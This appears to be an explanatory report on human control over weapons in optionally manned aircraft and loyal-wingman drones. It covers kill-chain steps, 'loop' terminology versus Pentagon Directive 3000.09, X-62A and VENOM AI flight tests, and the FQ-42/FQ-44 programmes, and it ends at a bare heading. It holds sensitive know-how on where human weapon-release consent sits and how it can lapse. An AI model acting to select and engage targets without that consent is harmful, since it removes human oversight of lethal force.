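# Optionally manned aircraft and loyal-wingman drones: how human control over their weapons is set, and how it could be removed

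## The kill chain and the human's place in it

An optionally manned aircraft is a military aircraft that can fly with or without a crew aboard. A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with crewed aircraft and carries out tasks a person gives it, without that person steering it by remote control. The US Air Force is buying armed loyal wingmen under a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, whose first two designs are the FQ-42 and the FQ-44. American officials say that a person still decides whether to fire when nobody is in the cockpit. How much that assurance covers depends on how one divides an attack into steps and which steps the person keeps.

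### Six steps and one example

The US military divides an attack into six steps, known together as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The US Army's targeting manual devotes an appendix to the six steps. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) illustrates the whole sequence with an air strike on Baghdad in April 2003. Saddam Hussein was reportedly sighted at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber was diverted at 2:48, and the strike had left a crater by 3.

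A hypothetical air-to-air encounter shows where people and machines fit in the kill chain. A crewed fighter is patrolling with an armed drone some distance ahead when an unknown aircraft comes within range of the drone's sensors.

To *find* the target, software has to separate a faint radar or infrared signal from the background. No person needs to take part at that moment, but people have already decided where the drone will search and whether it can turn on its radar, which might give away its position.

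To *fix* an aircraft means to establish where it is and, as far as possible, what it is. Software can compare its radar return and any radio emissions with a stored library, and check whether it answers a coded friend-or-foe signal. A person may decide whether that evidence is good enough to call the aircraft hostile. A mistake here affects the rest of the chain, because every later step relies on this identification.

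*Tracking* is the step that people hand over to machines most readily. The machine updates the target's position and speed many times a second and passes the track from one sensor to another, while the pilot may only tell the drone to keep its distance. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a machine following a target that a human has already identified raises far fewer problems than a machine finding a target and handing it to a human to follow. They recommend describing autonomy function by function, since an aircraft can be highly autonomous in one step and not at all in the next.

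At the *target* step, a person or a machine decides to attack this aircraft and chooses the weapon. Software can rank several contacts, work out which missile has the range, and propose a shot. The person can accept the proposal, refuse it, or accept it with limits, such as an expiry time. This approval, including any limits, is called a release consent.

*Engaging* covers the launch and the missile's flight. A machine can choose the moment of launch and guide the missile to the target. A person may be able to call off the attack, but the chance to do so shrinks quickly after launch.

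The next step is *assessment*, in which sensors look for debris or a track that stops, and software estimates whether the missile hit. If it missed, someone has to decide whether to shoot again. The scope of the earlier consent matters here, because it may have covered only one missile, or it may have covered that aircraft until it was destroyed.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon cannot engage a target until a person approves that engagement. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can engage by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no person able or expected to intervene.

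If the pilot in the example does nothing, perhaps because the radio has failed or another aircraft has taken up all his attention, the drone holds its fire when he is in the loop but shoots when he is on the loop.

The Pentagon's own policy uses different words. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited by its number as Directive 3000.09, has no "loop" terms at all. It defines these categories:

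- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

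The classification matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The wording may also change, because the president ordered the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select the target. Software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. In the air-to-air example, the definition reserves only part of one step for the pilot, who need not pull the trigger.

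The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, pairs the two vocabularies: in the loop with semi-autonomous, on the loop with operator-supervised, and out of the loop with autonomous. It adds that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the weapon's sophistication. The pairing is a useful first approximation, but it is inexact in several places, and an assurance given in one vocabulary can be weaker than it sounds in the other.

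The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon with a human "on the loop" is an autonomous weapon in Pentagon terms, even though the three "loop" phrases seem to describe separate categories. An official who denied having any weapon "out of the loop" would therefore not have denied having autonomous ones.

Semi-autonomous is also a looser standard than a strict reading of "in the loop". An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, which is the Department of Defense's own example. One human decision could thus cover four fighters, with software choosing the order and timing of the shots. The group has to be discrete, so "any aircraft of this model" does not qualify, but its edges are unclear. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, gives an example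 on land. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for each tank separately on the basis of the original decision.

The directive also requires weapons in every category to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop. In a note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The human judgment can therefore come before the kill chain begins.

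Usage is even less settled outside the Pentagon. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human *on* the loop, which conflicts with the Congressional Research Service's pairing. Its example is a self-aiming rifle that may time its own shot, but only at a target a person has chosen. The directive would also class that rifle as semi-autonomous, but its reason would be that a person selects the target. Diplomats use another phrase, "meaningful human control", which also has no agreed definition. This report uses the loop terms and the directive's categories as defined above.

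### An empty cockpit and an absent decision-maker

None of these categories depends on whether anyone is aboard. Four kinds of aircraft matter here, and only the remotely piloted kind has a matching term in the directive's glossary, which defines a "remotely operated platform" as one under the active control of an operator elsewhere.

| Kind of aircraft | People aboard | Who or what flies it | Where the person who approves a shot would be |
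|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | Always | The pilot, with help from an autopilot | In the cockpit |
| Remotely piloted | Never | An operator, over a data link | At the control station |
| Optionally manned | On some flights | The crew, or else a remote operator or software | In the cockpit or at a distance, depending on the flight |
| Loyal wingman | Never | Software, carrying out tasks that a person sets | In another aircraft or at a ground or ship station |

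Taking the pilot out of the cockpit doesn't require taking people out of the firing decision, and either change can happen without the other. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, yet an operator can choose every target and approve every missile launch. The US Navy's Phalanx gun defends crewed ships, and *Warfare* classes it among the weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, noting that a human's ability to monitor and react is poor compared with the machine's. The directive exempts such weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them, they protect crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and they select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets.

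Converting a fighter to fly without a pilot on board does not by itself change the category of any weapon it carries. A missile that needed an operator's selection before the conversion still needs one afterwards. But while a pilot in the cockpit can approve a shot with a switch, a person elsewhere depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam. This makes the human decision easier to lose, and gives planners a reason to ask whether the aircraft should be able to fire without it.

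### Machines that chose targets before modern AI

Weapons that pick their own targets have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is a drone that detects enemy radars by their transmissions and destroys them. The people who launch it choose an area and a type of target, but not the particular radar. Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a "specific target group", so the Harpy fits the definition of an autonomous weapon fairly well, and Just Security calls it arguably one.

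Guided missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. Such a missile leaves the aircraft before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has detected anything. It flies towards the target's expected position, switches the seeker on, and homes on what the seeker detects there, so a machine determines which object the missile will hit in the last part of the flight. The Department of Defense still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This condition concerns how people use the missile, not its design. If a crew fired the same missile into a region of sky in the hope that something hostile would be there, it would be hard to say that an operator had selected the target.

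Lundgren and Wood note that other old weapons, including missile interceptors and even landmines, also meet the standard definition, which a purely mechanical device could satisfy without any AI. (The Pentagon's directive excludes mines.) They argue that a definition this broad covers too many different things to be very useful in most debates. For aircraft, the breadth is useful in one respect, because it makes clear that some weapons already select their own targets.

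AI widens the range of targets a machine can pick out to include trucks and parked aircraft, which, unlike radars, don't reveal themselves by transmitting. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, Russia deployed an attack drone called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly use AI to recognise, select and strike targets without contact with an operator.

### Capability, settings and policy

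Three separate facts need to be established for any armed aircraft: what the system can do, what its settings allow it to do on a given flight, and what policy permits the people in charge of it to order. Reports about autonomous weapons often give only one of these facts, as if the other two followed from it.

The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril appear to be used with less autonomy than they are capable of. Just Security describes them as able to carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator *on* the loop. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator has to make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator *in* the loop. On this account, a drone that could be an autonomous weapon operates as a semi-autonomous one because of its makers'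 settings and its users' procedures, so an outsider who examined only the hardware would misclassify it.

The same difficulty arises in disputes over how a weapon was used. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. The manufacturer's intention does not establish how the drone was used in Libya, but a person may still have chosen the target beforehand even if the drone could attack without a data link.

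The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability to select and engage targets by itself, but a semi-autonomous weapon by the intention that it engage only targets an operator has selected. A wingman drone whose software could choose and attack a target, but whose settings make it wait for consent, could arguably fit both definitions. The Pentagon partly addresses this by exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, but a drone with an autonomous capability that nobody yet intends to use is harder to classify.

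Different people can change the aircraft's capabilities, its settings and the policy on its use. Engineers change the capabilities, usually over years. Changing a setting may take only a software load or an entry in a mission plan, depending on the design. Policy changes when an official with the authority signs a new document, and the aircraft may need no work.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The statement describes current practice and leaves open what the machines could do under other orders. The official was answering questions about a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April without public notice, that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For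 AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as saying that the speed of future warfare may require the armed forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

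## Aircraft that can fly with or without a crew

An aircraft that flies a whole mission without a crew needs software that can work every control the crew would use, sensors to replace the crew's eyes, and a radio link to people elsewhere. If it sometimes carries a crew, it also needs a way to pass authority between crew and computer, and safety limits that apply to both. Engineers have put much of this into fighters that still carry a pilot on every flight.

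### How a computer takes the controls

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Other software can send commands to the same computer. The best-documented example is the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a Lockheed Martin module passes flight data to the software under test, then converts that software's commands, such as a roll rate or a number of g, into lower-level commands for the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

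The Air Force had to add an auto-throttle to a newer group of test F-16s so that software could control their thrust, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026).

A pilot's eyesight is harder to replace. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another. A safety pilot aboard the aircraft under test would monitor the software and take over if it went wrong or if other traffic came close. During the final approach, the aircraft would stay level with the leader or below it so that the safety pilot could keep the leader in sight. An aircraft with no one aboard would have to rely on cameras, radar and position reports to track the leader and detect other traffic.

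The same analysis lists conditions that could lead to an accident, including loss of sensing, GPS dropout, broken communications and a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft. A takeover is especially serious when the aircraft is flying without a crew, because it has to accept commands by radio and has no pilot aboard to retake control.

Passing control between pilot and computer can be as simple as flipping a switch. Under Hobbs and colleagues' plan for the X-62A, an engineer in the back seat turns on the experimental software for each test, and the safety pilot in the front can take over at any moment. Control also returns to the safety pilot automatically if the aircraft leaves the flight envelope set for experiments, a range of speeds, angles and loads smaller than an ordinary F-16's. A "safety trip" then shuts off the experimental software and restores the normal F-16 controls.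 The ground station and the lead aircraft can also stop the test, but the safety pilot has the final say on safety. Without that ranking, two controllers with equal authority might give conflicting commands, with no rule for which to follow.

Some limits override the pilot as well. Automatic ground collision avoidance, an established example, predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method on the X-62A that blends the pilot's command with an escape manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the escape began immediately, and works out how much margin would remain. It then sends the aircraft this command:

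command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the remaining margin, and the constant *β* sets how early blending begins. When the margin is zero, λ equals 1 and the escape manoeuvre takes over completely. When *βh* is 3, the manoeuvre supplies about 5 per cent of the command, which the pilot barely notices.

In September 2024 a human pilot tried to defeat these limits during five flights. He tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software held the aircraft between them. He also demanded far more than the 4 g permitted, and the aircraft exceeded that limit only by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. No AI was flying, but the method works the same way whether a person or a program gives the original command.

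These limits cover height, position and g. An aircraft could obey every one of them while attacking the wrong target.

### Where the firing decision goes

When the aircraft flies without a crew, the decision to fire must be made remotely by a person, through consent given before take-off, or by the machine. A single mission can combine these.

A remote operator can keep a human fully in the loop. The aircraft finds a target, sends what its sensors have detected, and waits for the operator to decide whether it may fire. This requires a working link, so designers must choose what the aircraft does if the link fails. It could hold its fire and return to base, or continue with whatever it already has permission to do.

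Consent before take-off suits fixed targets. A commander can approve an attack on a runway or a bridge hours ahead, and the aircraft then carries it out much as a cruise missile would. Under Directive 3000.09, this can still be a semi-autonomous engagement, since an operator selected the target. But nobody checks the target again just before the attack. A crew who found refugees on the bridge could turn away, while an aircraft without a crew would need either a working link to an operator or software able to recognise the change and call off the attack. Prior consent is less useful in air combat, where the opponent may not have taken off when planning ends. Planners could approve attacks on anything hostile in a certain area, but the machine would then choose the targets, and the weapon would count as autonomous.

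Human control over an optionally manned aircraft's weapons might differ from flight to flight. A pilot on board could approve every shot, but on a flight without a crew the aircraft could carry the same missiles under a consent signed the night before. Anyone who promises that "a person decides" therefore has to include flights without a crew and state when the person decides.

### The B-21: an option without a date

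The B-21 Raider, Northrop Grumman's new stealth bomber, is the best-known aircraft that people call "optionally manned". The Air Force plans to buy at least 100. They will carry conventional and nuclear weapons, and separate commitments on human control cover the nuclear ones.

The label's origin is documented in a 2015 audit by the Pentagon's Inspector General of the programme that became the B-21. The news site TWZ obtained a heavily redacted copy two years later. According to *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026), the requirements included at least a stated desire for an optionally piloted mode, or the means to integrate one rapidly. A bomber with suitable computers and some spare space could meet the second version even if it could not fly without a crew when delivered.

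General Thomas Bussiere, when he led the Air Force command responsible for bombers, recommended that the B-21 carry one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who manages sensors and weapons. In July 2026 the Air Force chose two pilots instead, as on the older B-2, and said it would retrain some weapon systems officers to fly the B-21. It said that two pilots best supported the aircraft's "mission profile" and that it wanted to keep the retrained officers' combat experience. Neither reason shows how much the aircraft can do by itself. Trevithick sees strong signs that the design already includes a high level of automation, which could help a crew now and might someday allow uncrewed flight.

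*Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions and Advanced Automation* (Defense-Aerospace) reports that officials still speak of fully uncrewed sorties as a later step. *US Air Force confirms B-21 Raider will have two-pilot crew* (Singsit, 2026) describes the bomber as one that should be adaptable to crewed or uncrewed missions. The public record supports calling uncrewed flight a provision in the design, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan to use it, because the Air Force has announced no date for an uncrewed flight.

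A B-21 bomber released a weapon in flight for the first time in November 2026, and the first aircraft are due at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. The weapon was conventional, but its type was unclear, according to Cook (2026), in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*. The test did not show who would approve a weapon release if the bomber flew without a crew.

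### The X-62A dogfights, 2022–2023

Much more is public about the X-62A. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme's software went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years.

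The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and consisted of 12 flight tests. DARPA's software practised dogfighting (combat within sight of the opponent) against computer-generated enemies. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range, also against a simulated enemy. Both had to stay within the real airspace set aside for them. Engineers could replace one program with another in minutes, and the safety trips allowed a revised version to fly within hours, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*.

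By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

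Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout to monitor it and switch between AI programs. Defense News (2024) reported that they never had to take over. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat. By that standard, the trials succeeded. Officials declined to say how often the AI had beaten its human opponent, so nobody outside the programme can judge whether it fought better than a trained pilot.

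The opponent was an American crew on a planned exercise, so any shots were simulated. The software did not have to establish that the other aircraft was an enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A also did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air-to-air combat. The trials are good evidence that a learned program can handle a fighter at close quarters, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would shoot at the right aircraft.

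The X-62A has continued flying, including in the 2024 tests of the blended safety limits. The trade site BoltFlight reports in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* that a Lockheed Martin program later used the aircraft to practise evading missiles, with Test Pilot School students helping to define the threats.

### VENOM: six more F-16s

In November 2022, before the first X-62A trials, DARPA was already seeking proposals for a successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, that would work with sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. Its notice to companies described some of the problems involved as "previously avoided dimensions", DefenseScoop (2022) reported.

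One experimental jet was too few for that, so the Air Force and DARPA are modifying six F-16Cs under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). The first three reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, and the sixth had arrived by April 2025. Piloted flights to check the modified aircraft began in June 2026, and in July an AI program controlled one of them in flight, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026).

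The modification kit connects to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) presents this as proof that standard operational aircraft can be converted. Such conversions may matter more than the dogfights did, because the United States has one X-62A and hundreds of F-16s. The kit leaves a pilot in the cockpit to monitor the software, so this does not show that the converted jets are ready to fly empty.

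The announcements call this "human-on-the-loop" testing, a phrase also used in debates about weapons. Here it means that a person supervises the flying and can start and stop particular algorithms. DARPA's announcement describes automated controls and sensors but doesn't mention weapon release. A jet could fly under this kind of supervision while its pilot still had to authorize every shot.

The Air Force also does not intend to remove the pilot from these aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the two test squadrons, said in 2024 that there would "never be a time" when a VENOM aircraft flew without a human component. The Aviationist contrasts the VENOM aircraft with the QF-16, an F-16 that can already fly with nobody aboard but that the Air Force uses as a target.

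DARPA plans to move from single VENOM aircraft to several flying together, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights under AI control have become routine and that combat beyond visual range is the next goal. The lessons are meant to be used in the loyal-wingman programme.

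### A Swedish fighter and an American helicopter

AI has flown a fighter already in production, the Swedish Gripen E. Its maker, Saab, announced in June 2025 that Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, had controlled the jet on three flights between 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot aboard. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in practice combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

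Centaur handled the approach and cued the pilot when a shot was available, leaving him to act on its advice. In kill-chain terms, the software covered much of the "target" step and the pilot gave consent. He was still in the loop, and any shot was simulated, but he had a narrower judgement to make than if he had flown the approach himself. Software that proposes a shot in this way could send the same cue by radio to someone on the ground, who would lack the direct experience of the engagement that a pilot gets in the aircraft.

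The optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter has gone further in one respect, because it has flown without a crew. It grew out of ALIAS, a DARPA programme to build an automated co-pilot for existing aircraft. Trevithick notes that ALIAS centred on MATRIX, a flight-control package from Lockheed Martin, whose Sikorsky division makes the Black Hawk. In February 2022, a Black Hawk with this equipment flew for about 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard. Later that year, it carried medical supplies and other cargo in an Army exercise in Arizona.

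MATRIX controlled the flying, including take-off and landing, and the demonstrations involved no weapons. A helicopter flying supplies without a crew can be useful without anyone having to decide who would approve a shot. The same equipment can reduce the crew's workload on one flight and replace the crew on another.

### What a safety pilot hides

Safety pilots made the fighter tests possible. Kohler says that authorities had historically prohibited machine learning in flight-critical systems because of high risk and a lack of independent control. A pilot who can disconnect the AI provides that control. Proving the software safe in advance might be impractical. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous control system may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

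The pilot's presence limits what the X-62A results can show. Every safety trip on the aircraft gives control to a person in the front seat. With no one aboard, control would have to pass to something else, such as a simpler autopilot, a remote operator or an automatic return to base, and the dogfight trials tested none of these.

The record of no interventions is also limited evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had tested the same software in comparable conditions, zero takeovers would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 13 takeovers per 100 flights. An air force might accept that risk in a cheap drone, but probably not in a bomber. The engineers also kept rewriting the software, so there is even less evidence for any single version.

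A pilot's ability to rescue the aircraft has limits too. If the two F-16s were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in just over a second. That was too little time for a person to see what the AI did at the closest point and then correct it. Safety at that range depended largely on careful planning, the gradual build-up of the tests and the automatic limits, as well as on the pilot.

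The planned test conditions are also much easier than those of a war. The flight that Hobbs and colleagues designed would take place in daylight and good weather, with scripted or preplanned manoeuvres and nobody trying to interfere. If anything unforeseen happened, the pilots would take control and end the test. That is sensible when people are aboard, but it means the test would not show how an uncrewed combat aircraft handles unforeseen situations with no pilot aboard to take over.

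The tests are weakest as evidence about weapons. Because a pilot is aboard, nobody has to wait for a remote operator's answer or decide what the aircraft may do without one. The shots are also simulated, so misidentifying a target harms no one. Even thousands of flawless sorties like these would not show whether an AI program should be trusted to choose targets, or how well a remote operator would supervise its choices.

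## Wingman drones and the software that flies them

A loyal wingman has no cockpit, so there is no pilot aboard to take back the controls, as there always was in the experimental F-16s. The US Air Force has ordered two models into production under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. It buys their mission software separately from the aircraft, so the company that builds a drone may have no part in writing the software that proposes its shots.

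### The FQ-42 and the FQ-44

General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, builds the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril, which makes the Altius, builds the FQ-44A Fury. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that the Air Force first used both names in September 2026. Earlier reports use the maker's nickname for the FQ-42, Dark Merlin. The prototypes first flew in August and October 2025.

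The Fury is small for a fighter. It is about 20 feet long with a 17-foot wingspan, according to Blue Force Technologies, which designed it before Anduril bought the company in 2023. An F-16 is nearly 50 feet long. Both drones should have long range for their class. In May 2025 the Air Force announced that the first CCAs would have a combat radius (how far an aircraft can fly out, fight and still get home) of more than 700 miles. That is more than an F-22 or F-35 has, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*.

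The FQ-44 carries its weapons externally, which Anduril says makes loads easy to change. The FQ-42 has an internal weapons bay. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it had fired a missile from this bay by December 2026. An internal bay usually makes an aircraft harder to detect by radar but limits what fits inside.

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force Chief of Staff, described the first batch of drones, known as Increment 1, as air-to-air, and said it was too early to decide whether Increment 2 should attack ground targets (Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*). But the FQ-44 has already gone through fit checks with air-to-ground munitions. If the drones do take on ground attack, their software will have to handle targets that are much easier to confuse with civilian objects than a fighter at 30,000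 feet.

The Air Force awarded the production contracts on 17 June 2026, four months early. They cover the first three lots, but the service withheld the contracts' value, the number of aircraft and the split between the two companies. The unit cost is classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, would say only that the cost met or beat the goal of one-third the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. Defense Daily gives an Air Force estimate of $20 million for the air vehicle without mission equipment.

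In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that at least 500 would be in service by 2032, and the long-term goal is about 1,000. To meet the 2032 target, the service would have to add up to 350 aircraft in about two years. Anduril says it aims to build 150 a year alone, so production might keep up.

The figure of 500 aircraft is best read as an intention that depends on several future budgets. At $20 million each, 500 air vehicles would cost $10 billion without sensors or weapons. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to start buying them, enough for about 50 at that price if all of it went on airframes. Congress had not approved the request by September, when a temporary law was holding spending near the previous year's level until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans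 to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*.

F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct these drones from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the F-47, a fighter still in development. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. People on the ground can also direct the drones, as they did in the earlier tests of the mission software.

### Two programs aboard each drone

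Wingman drones use separate software to fly the aircraft and to carry out the mission. The flight software, called flight autonomy, handles take-off, landing and following a set path. General Atomics has demonstrated push-button take-offs and landings, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software for CCAs* (2026) stresses that the software for them is separate from the mission software. Faults in this basic software can still be serious. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026, and test flights stopped for about six weeks before resuming with a software fix.

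Mission autonomy software takes a person's instruction and works out how to follow it. On the first CCAs, it receives tasks from pilots in other aircraft, sends sensor data back to them, and handles what FlightGlobal (2026) calls air-to-air weapons employment. FlightGlobal also lists targeting among the software's jobs. Most of the kill chain therefore runs through this software, including the points where a person is supposed to give approval.

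Three companies are competing to supply it:

- Shield AI's Hivemind flew the X-62A in its 2023 dogfights and has run on more than 15 kinds of aircraft, including a drone used in Ukraine. It first flew the YFQ-44A on 24 February 2026.
- Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February 2026 while an operator on the ground sent it commands. Collins has worked on it for over ten years, mostly in secret.
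- Anduril's Lattice joined the contest in June, which makes Anduril the only company with CCA contracts for both aircraft and software.

The February flights were early steps. A Collins manager told FlightGlobal that month that the company was concentrating on the Air Force's first priorities, "aviating and navigating", and moving quickly towards tactical uses. Shield AI said that Hivemind had handled changes to its mission in flight and some initial behaviours. Four hours of obeying commands accurately is useful evidence that the connection works, but it shows little about how the software would behave in a fight.

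The companies and the Air Force describe the same software differently. Shield AI says that Hivemind takes the role of a human pilot or operator and can complete missions without human intervention, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. As with the Altius, both descriptions can be accurate, because the first is about what the software can do and the second is about how the aircraft is meant to be used.

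### The standard between them

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard that lets the mission software work with different aircraft. An interface standard like this sets the format of the messages two programs exchange and leaves each program's inner workings to its developers. A mission program could instruct an aircraft to fly to a certain point, or request its radar tracks, without containing code for that aircraft's rudder or radar, which the aircraft's own software would control.

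The government owns the standard, which every company supplying CCA mission software has to follow, but it only buys licences for Hivemind and Sidekick. Owning the standard lets it control which messages may cross the interface. To find out why a program proposed a particular shot, the Air Force needs access to the vendor's program or very thorough testing from outside.

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put A-GRA on both prototypes. The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as showing that mission software can be separated from the aircraft it runs on. Sidekick was then flying on the YFQ-42A, and Hivemind was flying, or about to fly, on the YFQ-44A. These are two of the four possible pairings. Collins and Shield AI both told FlightGlobal that their software could work with either design. That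 is plausible because both aircraft use the same standard, but moving a program to a second aircraft is a harder test than getting each program to work on one.

### The link and the screen

The remaining parts are the radio link to the drone and the screen a person uses to give orders. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for a CCA. L3Harris supplied the radios and a data link called BANSHEE for the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*.

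A similar flight in February 2026 used government autonomy software running on the F-22 itself, with a pilot interface made by the company Autonodyne. The pilot could change the drone's waypoints, send it on patrol and have it deal with simulated threats. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test* describes this as a replacement for the tablet, which a General Atomics executive had admitted is hard to manage while flying a fighter. Touchscreens are still in use, however, and Trevithick wrote in December that tablet-like devices built into the cockpit had been the main focus so far.

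The pilot's screen affects human control because it determines how much the pilot knows when approving an action. It can show only what the mission software selects and the data link can carry. If the software has discarded a doubtful radar return or labelled an aircraft hostile, the pilot may never see the evidence behind that decision.

The person at the screen may also change during a flight. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of drones to one another during operations. Consent to release a weapon is harder to hand over than steering, because the new pilot would need to know whether the previous one had approved a shot, against which aircraft and until when.

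### "Defend this patrol area"

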